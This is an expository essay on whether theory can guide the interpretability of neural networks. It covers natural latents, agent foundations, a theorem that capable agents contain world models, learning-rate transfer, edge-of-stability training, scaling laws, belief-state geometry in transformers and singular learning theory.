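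Combining the parts can be hard even in a tiny network. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, the hard part was choosing among many incompatible ways to fit the neurons together, not explaining any single neuron.

Researchers on the bottom-up route can answer that they study circuits, not isolated neurons, and test whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour. This answer is reasonable for one behaviour at a time but weaker for safety, because a complete account of the name-completion circuit leaves the rest of the model unexplained. Wentworth thinks an adequate theory must also show that no important reasoning bypasses the structures researchers know how to recognise.

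A related contrast is between engineering and reverse engineering. Reverse engineers start with a capable system that nobody understands and try to explain it, while engineers start with methods they understand and try to make them more capable. If the difficulty is that the explanation is too complex for people to understand, reverse engineering doesn't obviously avoid it, because a full explanation of a capable system would be just as complex whichever way people reached it.

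But engineering has the same problem, since a large, carefully documented program can still behave in ways its programmers did not intend, and they would need something like interpretability to find out why. People who draw this contrast tend to recommend working both bottom-up and top-down. The contrast is therefore a reason not to rely on dissection alone, but it only weakly supports the claim that theory must come first.

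### What makes a latent natural

Natural latents are the most developed piece of Wentworth's theory. The two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

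They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that each part of the environment be enough to recover Λ by itself:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and something already certain has an entropy of zero. If ε is zero, each part reveals Λ exactly.

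The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy over the same parts. X₁ and X₂ are independent once the mediator is known, so the mediator must carry all the information they share. A redundant latent can be read off either part, so it is included in that shared information, and the mediator determines it. Two natural latents each satisfy both conditions, so each determines the other. Alice's and Bob's latents therefore carry the same information, even if Alice and Bob use different names and mathematics.

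The theorem survives small errors. In the two-part case, if Λ mediates with an error of ε(med) bits and Λ′ is redundant to within ε(red) bits, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(med) + 2ε(red)

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since conditioning on X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in every case, she must therefore be able to recover it from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone. So if Bob's latents need only satisfy mediation, Alice's latent must be natural to guarantee that it is a function of his.

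### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin's bias is either 30 or 70 per cent heads, with equal probability, and someone flips it 2,000 times. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the second 1,000. Alice's latent is the bias. Once she knows it, seeing one batch doesn't help her predict the other, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy holds almost exactly. After one batch, the odds that the bias is 70 per cent are

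(7/3)^(heads − tails) to 1

Even a batch with 510 heads and 490 tails gives odds of about 23 million to one, and a typical batch with 700 heads gives odds of more than 10¹⁴⁷ to one. A coin with a bias of 30 per cent has less than a one in 10³⁹ chance of landing heads at least 500 times in a batch.

Bob has never thought about biases. His latent is whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. This is also natural to an excellent approximation, because the second batch will almost certainly have the same majority. As the theorem requires, Alice can work out Bob's latent from hers and Bob can work out hers from his. Other possible latents fail one of the conditions:

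| Possible latent | Does it make the batches independent? | Can each batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Whether most of the first batch were heads | Almost exactly | Almost certainly |
| The exact number of heads in the first batch | Yes | No, the second batch leaves about 5.9 bits of uncertainty |
| The fact that the coin has two sides | No, the batches still share about one bit | Yes |

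The exact number of heads determines the bias, since 712 heads can hardly come from the 30 per cent coin, but the same bias could produce either 712 heads or 697. A natural latent is in this sense the smallest mediator. It keeps what the batches share and leaves out the chance variation in each. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that, for this reason, a system that can pass on only limited information will often come to represent natural latents.

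The bias is no longer close to natural if X₁ and X₂ are single flips instead of batches, because each flip leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias. The example is also easier because the coin has only two possible biases. In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, every bias from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and 1,000 flips reveal it only to within about three percentage points. They therefore consider the median flip, which is heads if most flips were heads. One batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

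### From coins to concepts

Critics of this research mostly accept the theorems but question how far they reach. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner summarised an earlier version of the theory, wrote out formal proofs of several results and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to AI safety. One of their complaints was that the theorems applied to infinitely many variables. Another reviewer, who had tried to develop a similar theory himself, raised the same problem. The world contains finitely many windows, so a theorem that holds only in the infinite case does not apply to the concept of a window.

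Wentworth accepted this criticism and later acknowledged that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely address the criticism, since they apply to as few as two variables and have explicit error bounds. The bounds get worse as the number of variables grows, but Wentworth and Lorell show that grouping variables often avoids this, as with the batches of flips.

The same reviewer's deeper concern was when and why compact summaries of the world exist, which the new theorems don't resolve. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some fact that either variable alone determines with certainty. Temperature comes close because collisions between molecules quickly erase nearly all other information about the gas. A die of unknown bias works too, as does a system in which some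 properties change slowly while the rest are constantly reshuffled. Nobody has derived "window" or "honesty" in this way, though these are closer to the concepts safety researchers care about.

There has been a longer argument about how to divide the world into variables. Alice and Bob must agree on what X₁ and X₂ are before the theorem applies to them. Wentworth thinks physics settles this, because things mostly affect their neighbours, so no reasonable mind would treat five scattered patches of space as one variable. A critic replied that physicists do something similar when they describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. Others go further and object on philosophical grounds that even temperature depends on an observer's choice of which details to ignore. The coin example shows that the choice of variables can matter, but also that the requirement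 is fairly loose, since Alice and Bob could split the 2,000 flips into halves in many ways and the bias would still be natural.

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader hypothesis that many kinds of minds will converge on the same useful summaries. One difficulty is saying what would count against this hypothesis, since its supporters don't regard every system with unusual concepts as a counterexample. The theorem is clearer on this point because it covers only reasoners who make the same predictions about the same things, and whose latents fully explain the connection between those things. A frog that sees only small moving objects is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the frog doesn't predict most of what people predict. Researchers would likewise have to show that a language model meets these conditions before using the theorem to draw conclusions about the model's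 concepts.

Some concepts may also depend on the mind that has them. "Love" and "humour" describe reactions that people have because of how their brains work, and an AI with a different design might find these concepts much less useful than "tree". It could still learn them to predict people, but the guarantee would be weakest for human values, which Wentworth most wants to translate.

Commenters on his 2025 plan also say he generalises too fast, like the natural philosophers whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to the most general principles. In their view, he treats a particular tree, which persists through time, and the category "tree", which covers many separate things, as cases of the same phenomenon, although linguists have good reasons to distinguish them. One commenter thinks asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong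 economy.

Wentworth and Lorell make a more modest claim than the one these commenters attack. They call their conditions a first step, and Wentworth is now looking for the next one. He also warns in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that the most common way theorists choose a bad ontology is by adopting an arbitrary mathematical definition. The objection still has force, because the proofs don't rule out that the definition of natural latents is arbitrary too. The proofs identify exactly which latents carry one kind of guarantee, which is a good reason to study those latents, but they don't establish whether minds use them.

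Even a perfect theory of natural latents would describe only what information a system should carry. Interpretability researchers also need to know how a network encodes that information. A transformer and Mamba could both retain the bias of a coin but store it in quite different forms, and the theory gives no reason to expect a direction, a neuron or anything else in particular. Chan, Lang and Jenner also raised this gap, and Wentworth agreed that it was a central problem.

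### A theory of reasoning agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first organisations to work on AI safety, made a different case for starting with theory. Its researchers wanted a complete and principled description of how an agent should reason and decide. They thought advanced AI would have enormous effects, that people might be unable to correct it after a certain point, and that small design mistakes could then be catastrophic. Developers who can't describe good reasoning will probably make many such mistakes. The researchers didn't need to predict any particular failure to make this argument, because they thought fundamental understanding would help with failures nobody had thought of.

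MIRI's research concerned gaps in existing theories. Standard probability theory, for example, assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But a real reasoner that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one in ten, even though logic fixes the digit. MIRI wanted a theory of this kind of uncertainty. It also wanted a theory of decisions for agents that others can predict or copy, a theory of learning for agents that are part of the world they study, and an account of how an agent could trust a more powerful successor without simulating it.

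One sympathetic outside assessment accepted that these gaps are real but gave the research only about a 10 per cent chance of being very helpful for safety, given the alternatives. It found no case in which a complete, axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix a real one. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, has inspired some machine learning researchers, but they haven't used it to diagnose faults in their systems. A practical system can only approximate such an ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Few AI researchers had taken up the work, though they had shown much more interest in other problems MIRI proposed.

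Defenders of abstract research can point out that basic scientists driven by confusion often found things that engineers later needed. They can also argue that advanced AI may not resemble current systems. That would weaken the evidence from current systems, but also the evidence for any particular theory.

Language models have since made the fit look worse. Critics say the early research assumed that an AI's decision-making is separable from its picture of the world, that it is much simpler than that picture and open to human understanding, and that it comes closer to a theoretical ideal as the system becomes more capable. In a language model, the same weights store facts and produce decisions. The model learns concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis" as it learns any others, and nobody has extracted a compact decision procedure that would work with a different store of facts.

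One response is that a theory of good reasoning was never meant to describe existing systems. Interpretability researchers who find an algorithm in a network could still use the theory to judge whether the algorithm is a good one. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a standard of comparison, but it gives up the claim that the theory describes what trained networks contain, which is the claim that matters for the top-down route as an approach to interpretability.

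### Capable agents and world models

A more recent theorem about agents avoids most of these assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem applies to agents with any architecture or training, and it doesn't require them to keep their knowledge separate from their decisions.

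"World model" has many meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions along with observations. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly for a table of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

Their theorem depends on assumptions about both the environment and the agent:

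- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent can observe the whole state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

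A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The number δ is the agent's failure rate compared with an ideal agent.

From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

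The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it attempts. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light with an unknown probability. The agent's goal is to predict correctly, before the first of 100 presses, whether the light will come on at most k times or more than k times. A good agent commits to whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more" to "at most" when k reaches 70, the probability must be about 0.7, so its choices reveal the probability even though it never states one.

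With a failure rate of 10 per cent and a true probability of 0.5, the bound on the error falls as the agent masters longer goals:

| Steps in the longest goals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 |

The bound is less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001 and goals of 101 steps, the error could be 0.005, five times the probability. An agent can therefore do well by this standard while knowing very little about unlikely outcomes, which may include the accidents that safety researchers worry about most.

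Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem fails for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. The choices of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. On their account, the need to combine several steps forces an agent to learn how the world works.

They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents increasing amounts of experience, and repeated the training ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the goals got longer, roughly in line with the theorem. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, though the environment was tiny.

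Other assumptions would be harder to relax. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which means nothing can be permanently broken, and this is not true of any real environment. It also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment, whereas people and robots see only part of theirs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with such partial views.

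The theorem comes close to what the top-down route is meant to provide, because it applies to systems that nobody has examined. It is general because it is about behaviour. It would apply equally to an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal, even though such a table has no circuits. Researchers therefore can't use the theorem to find where in a network the world model is, or whether the network uses that model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the model is encoded in the agent's choices.

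They think this has an advantage over methods that read a network's activations. Researchers may have to refit a probe after every change to the network, and it can be unclear how much of the recovered model was in the network and how much was in the probe. Their procedure also works when a company keeps its weights secret. But it can underestimate how much an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and a probe might detect knowledge that never affects the agent's choices.

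People can easily overstate theorems of this kind. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows only that under certain strong assumptions the controller acts predictably. A controller that takes the same action in every state would qualify, even though it has no model of the system. Wentworth's reviewer similarly thought that the early work on natural abstraction made claims in English that went well beyond its mathematics.

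### Learning from experiments

Many critics object less to particular theorems than to how rarely theorists test them. They argue that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and that a wrong theory can be as elegant as a right one. The well-known cases in which pure mathematics turned out to describe the world are misleading, because people forget the far more numerous cases in which it didn't. Some researchers who work on the foundations of agency say they struggle to imagine an experiment that would help, which alarms critics.

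Theorists reply that reflection produced many of the ideas science depends on, including Turing's account of computation, Shannon's theory of information and Galileo's treatment of motion. They also say that the agents they want to understand don't exist yet, and that the field lacks understanding rather than data. The critics answer that experiments later corrected and confirmed the ideas that lasted. They add that present AI systems pursue goals to some extent and are easy to study, so if a theory of agency explains nothing about them or about people, there is little reason to expect it to describe whatever comes next.

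The critics have the stronger argument here, partly because Wentworth's own modest experiment exposed a fault in a definition that had looked reasonable. He tested a simple version of the idea that one could find an agent inside a physical system by looking for a probabilistic model embedded in it, using biologists' equations for how *E. coli* bacteria move towards food. The results were extremely unstable because the definition left too much open. As he explains in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he concluded that definitions of this kind omit constraints that people rely on when they recognise an agent.

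Wentworth and Lorell offer proofs and examples for natural latents but report no experiments on trained networks. Wentworth had earlier run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, using a different version of the theory. He defends his priorities by arguing that an experiment is uninformative until one knows what to measure, and says he runs experiments when he expects to learn from them. Wentworth and Lorell take their evidence that networks share concepts from other people's work, including that of Huh and colleagues. Vision and language models agree mostly at a coarse level, which fits a theory in which minds share broad summaries and differ in detail, but would fit many others too.

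A stronger test would start from the theory. Researchers could choose data for which they can calculate a natural latent, train networks of several designs to predict one part of the data from another, and check whether the networks keep that latent and discard other information. The coin would be a poor choice, because almost any theory predicts that a good network will learn its bias. The test would be most informative if the calculation identified a variable that nobody would have thought to look for.

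## What has theory predicted before anyone looked inside?

Researchers have already tested some theories of learning in roughly this way. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated a fractal shape from the statistics of a data source, then trained a transformer on the data and found the shape in its activations. The order matters because theorists can adjust an explanation of something already observed until it fits. They can still support such an explanation by using it to predict something new. The size of the networks also matters, since a prediction that holds for a network with a hundred thousand weights may fail for one with billions.

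### Tuning a large network on a small one

Simon and colleagues use the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that would calculate how training changes a network, much as classical mechanics calculates how forces move an object. They want it to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. Its most useful prediction so far concerns the learning rate, η, which is the size of each training step. Companies can't afford to train their largest models many times to find the best rate, so they want to find it on a small model. With the usual settings this doesn't work, because the best rate falls as the network's layers get wider.

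The reason is that random terms add up differently from coordinated ones. A neuron sums the outputs of all d units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. Before training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the total grows only as √d. Designers compensate by making the starting weights about 1/√d in size. But a training step moves every weight in a direction that lowers the loss, so the changes reinforce one another and their total can grow as d. The optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly η, however steep the gradient is. If the inputs are about 1 in size, one step can therefore change the neuron's total by about η × d:

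| Width d | Learning rate η | Change in the neuron's total after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

A learning rate that suits a narrow network would overwhelm what the neurons in a wide one had computed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to choose a rate at which one training step changes a neuron's input by the same amount at any width. For hidden layers, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) divides a base rate by the width, d. An engineer can then find the best base rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

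This rule is part of maximal update parameterization, which Yang and colleagues derived by taking the network's width to infinity. Simon and colleagues report that every way of scaling the settings with width under which training neither diverges nor stalls has one of two outcomes. Either the features stay near their random starting point and the network fits the data through the combined effect of a huge number of tiny changes, or the features adapt to the data. Maximal update parameterization produces the second outcome. The theory therefore predicts whether a very wide network will learn features, but not which features it will learn.

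Theorists derived the rule before experiments confirmed that it was useful. When researchers trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under the new ones. According to Simon and colleagues, the rule also works for production-size models, which are far larger than the networks theorists usually test. The rule is a claim about any sufficiently wide network of a given design, made before anyone trains it, so it has the form an architecture-level theory would need.

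A result about infinite width doesn't explain why the best learning rate settles at the widths engineers use. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gave the first proof that it settles, but only for networks without nonlinear steps. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the method helps mainly early in training, unless engineers adjust weight decay, the setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step.

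### Training at the edge of stability

Another success of learning mechanics began with an observation. The sharpness of a network is the curvature of its loss in the most steeply curved direction. In a simple case with one weight w and a loss of ½sw², the sharpness is s, and one training step replaces w with

(1 − ηs) · w

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25 and settles at the minimum. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and keeps growing in magnitude. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

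This calculation is much older than deep learning. On its own, it suggests that training should either stay below the boundary or fail, but Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training can reach the boundary and still make progress. They trained networks of three designs to classify small photographs, using the whole dataset at every step. Sharpness climbed to about 2/η and hovered there while the loss kept falling. When they changed the learning rate, sharpness leveled off at the new value of 2/η.

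Damian and colleagues explained the plateau a year later. Once sharpness passes the boundary, the weights start swinging from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. Because the valley isn't a perfect parabola, the swings push the weights along it towards a wider part, where the sharpness is lower. The swings then die down, training raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues extended this explanation by separating the jagged path of the weights into a smooth average path and the swings around it. The theory came after the plateau was observed, but Simon and colleagues report that it also makes quantitative predictions about where the weights go, and that these predictions closely match experiments.

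The theory doesn't explain why sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in networks without nonlinear operations, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The best-tested version of the theory also assumes that every training step uses all the data. Language models train on small batches with optimisers such as Adam, and theorists haven't fully extended the theory to either.

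### A law that theory can't yet derive

The regularity that has influenced practice most is the scaling law. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For size N, the law has roughly the form

loss = a · N^(−α)

An exponent α of 0.1, for instance, would mean that a network ten times as large has 79 per cent of the smaller network's loss. Researchers discovered these laws by plotting measurements, and theorists still don't know what determines the exponent. Some proposed explanations are based on features of the data, such as the number of dimensions along which it varies, or the many skills a task requires, which range from very common to very rare. Other work suggests that the architecture and optimiser matter too. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can robustly predict the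 exponents in realistic settings from the data and architecture, although they see recent progress.

The lack of a theory does little harm when planning a training run, because an engineer can still measure the exponent on a few small models and extrapolate. It does matter to someone who wants to know whether an untried architecture will scale better than a transformer, because they have to train networks of the new design to find out. An architecture-level theory was supposed to make that training unnecessary.

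### What aggregate quantities leave out

Loss, sharpness and the best learning rate each summarise a network in a single number, so two models could match on all three and still contain different circuits.

Some results come closer to predicting what a network represents. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for deep networks without nonlinear steps, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Such a network learns patterns linking inputs to outputs in order of strength, starting with the strongest. If the difference between plants and animals accounts for more variation in a dataset about living things than the difference between robins and canaries, the network learns it earlier. Later studies found that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. These studies confirm only the general tendency, because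 the exact solution doesn't apply to the networks they used.

For networks that sort inputs into classes, the observation came before the theory. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that, by the end of training, the last hidden layer places all the examples of a class close to one point, and that the points for different classes are equally far apart. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the usual loss when training also penalises large weights. The result is precise, but it would be the same if someone swapped the labels "cat" and "lorry", so a theory has to use the structure of the data to predict what a network represents.

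### Beliefs about a hidden source

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study how well anyone can predict a chaotic system. In the simplest case, the data come from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can best predict the next one by tracking how probable each hidden state is, given all the tokens so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

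If η now stands for the belief state instead of the learning rate, the update after a token x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The entry of the matrix T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities sum to one. This update applies Bayes' rule once for each token.

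Shai and colleagues' main example is a source called Mess3, which has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. For A, the matrix is

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. After an A, the first column contributes (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3 = 0.283, and each of the others contributes 0.025. These add up to 0.333, which is the probability of seeing an A. Dividing by it gives a belief of 0.85 in state 1 and 0.075 in each of the others. Repeating the calculation for longer sequences gives:

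| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each row is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Anyone who knows the source can draw this fractal without training a network. The theory predicts that a network trained to guess the next token will have the same arrangement of points somewhere in its activations.

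Belief states resemble natural latents but aren't the same thing. A belief state satisfies the mediation condition because, once it is known, the past adds no information about the future. It also meets half of the redundancy condition, since it can be computed from the past, but it generally fails the other half because the future usually isn't enough to recover it. The two theories can therefore make different predictions about which variables a network will represent, even for the same data.

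### Finding the predicted shape

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and roughly 140,000 weights. They then fitted a linear map from the activations after the last layer to the correct belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the examples and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't always produce a fractal.

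The fractal is a less demanding test than it looks, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly, and the network has to compute those probabilities anyway. A second source separates the belief state from the next-token probabilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that kept only the information needed to predict the next token could discard the first bit, but it would then be unable to predict the third.

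The transformer trained on this source kept the distinction. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). No single layer contained the whole arrangement, which the researchers found only by combining the activations of all the layers.

The theory explains only part of this success. A theorem guarantees that if a recurrent network predicts as well as possible, its state holds everything in the past that matters for the future. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that this idea extends to transformers. Nothing in the theory requires a network to store beliefs in a form that a linear map can read, and a hand-built transformer solves the bit task without doing so. We know only from experiments that ordinary training leads to the linear form. Shai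 and colleagues also did not show that the network updates its beliefs with anything like the formula. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question and proposes a way for attention to carry out a restricted version of the update.

### The same beliefs in recurrent networks

The argument depends on the data and the task, so it should apply to other architectures. Shai and colleagues expected to see the same geometry in Mamba, and reported that a follow-up project had already found it in recurrent networks. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested the idea more systematically in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on each of four sources. Each network had four layers of 64 units and read eight tokens at a time.

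Only one of the sources was an ordinary hidden Markov model. The others have no finite list of hidden states, but a few numbers can still summarise the past perfectly when updated with rules from quantum physics or a generalisation of it. The networks are ordinary software, and "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the summary. For one source, the predicted beliefs lie in a disc instead of a triangle. These sources make the test harder to pass by accident, because a researcher without the theory would have no reason to look for a disc.

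All four architectures learned the predicted shapes. In the transformers and one of the recurrent designs, the angles between mapped activations closely matched those between the predicted beliefs, with an R² of at least 0.99. The match was much worse (0.36 to 0.88) for beliefs based on only the last three tokens, and untrained networks also fitted poorly. Riechers and colleagues call the geometry universal, which is a strong claim to base on sixteen small networks that all used one random seed. Still, the agreement is closer than in most comparisons of language models across architectures.

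The networks are similar in what they represent. An attention layer and a recurrent layer must update the beliefs in different ways, but the geometry would look the same in either case. Computational mechanics therefore predicts what architectures have in common but predicts little about how they differ.

### Many variables at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five independent variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a full belief state would need 242 dimensions. Tracking each variable separately would take only ten, two for each variable. Shai and colleagues recognised this problem in 2024, writing that beliefs about a realistic board game would not fit in the residual stream without compression.

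*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests five such variables and finds the economical arrangement, in which each variable has its own plane in the activations, nearly at right angles to the others. The separation appears as early as the token embeddings. It seems less clean in models trained on ordinary text, where *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) finds that variables that change independently in a text can occupy overlapping subspaces that aren't at right angles. The prediction of separate planes holds where the training data has cleanly separate variables, which is probably rare in natural language.

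### Beliefs in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested the theory on six open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They put 20,000 tokens from a hidden source into the prompt without training the model on that source, so the model had to infer the pattern from the prompt. Of the 40 sources, 30 were new designs that the models are unlikely to have seen. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, a linear map could recover the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source.

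The scores are high partly because activations contain a lot of information about recent tokens, whether or not the sequence has structure. Even when the models read sequences with little or no structure, a linear map could recover fairly well the beliefs that the recent tokens would have implied. But the scores were usually higher for the real sources, and the gap was larger where the theory predicted it would be. For two of the four families of sources, the activations also contained more information about the belief state than next-token probabilities could explain.

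Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state at the last ten tokens with the encoding of a different belief, and the model's prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't produce the same shift. This is causal evidence in models tens of thousands of times larger than the 2024 transformer, and the theory had specified the target in advance. But the researchers chose sources that the models could already predict well, and they couldn't establish whether the information a belief carries beyond the next token affects later predictions.

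Random-looking letters are unlike the text language models usually read. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in prose instead. He had a language model write about 100 million tokens while he nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, which he arranged in a ring. About once every 20 tokens, he switched to one of the two neighbouring directions. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text. Because he knew the ring and the nudges, he could calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the hidden variable at every token.

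The new model's activations tracked those beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Reading the current direction from the activations gave the right answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal reader and 12.5 per cent for guessing. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random scored an R² of 0.41, so most of the score comes from recognising the direction from recent words. The other 0.08 seems to come from having learned the ring, because the difference disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at text before the first change of direction, where the ring doesn't help. The eight directions also formed a faint ring in the model's activations, and of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best.

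Natural text that nobody has tampered with is the hardest case, because nobody knows its hidden variables. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a similar shape. A group can form a triangle by accident if each feature simply covers a different kind of text. To rule this out, he tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 groups passed in at least one of two tests, while none of three random control groups did. (A table caption in the paper reports one control group as passing, but the figures in the table agree with the text.)

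In one of the five groups, the corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person, and pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's writing to match more often than in any other group. For most groups, this steering worked no better than for the controls. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. It also differs in kind from the evidence in the earlier experiments, where the theory specified the exact position of every point. Here the theory predicts only that shapes of a certain type should exist, and a search through thousands of features might well find some.

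Reading a belief state from a network doesn't guarantee that the network uses it consistently. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which models passed standard tests for an internal model of the world but treated equivalent situations differently.

### The volume of good solutions

Singular learning theory starts from the shape of the loss around a trained network. Many settings of the weights can give the same function, and the theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how many. Take all the weights near a trained solution whose loss is within ε of its minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, approximately as

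V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If every one of d weights affects the loss in the ordinary way, λ equals d/2, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains. Networks usually have a lower value, because some combinations of weights can change with little or no effect. Three losses with two weights show the difference:

| Loss near the minimum | Area of good solutions when ε falls to a hundredth | λ |
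|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Falls to a hundredth | 1 |
| w₁², so w₂ has no effect | Falls to a tenth | ½ |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, so the bottom is very flat | Falls to a tenth | ½ |

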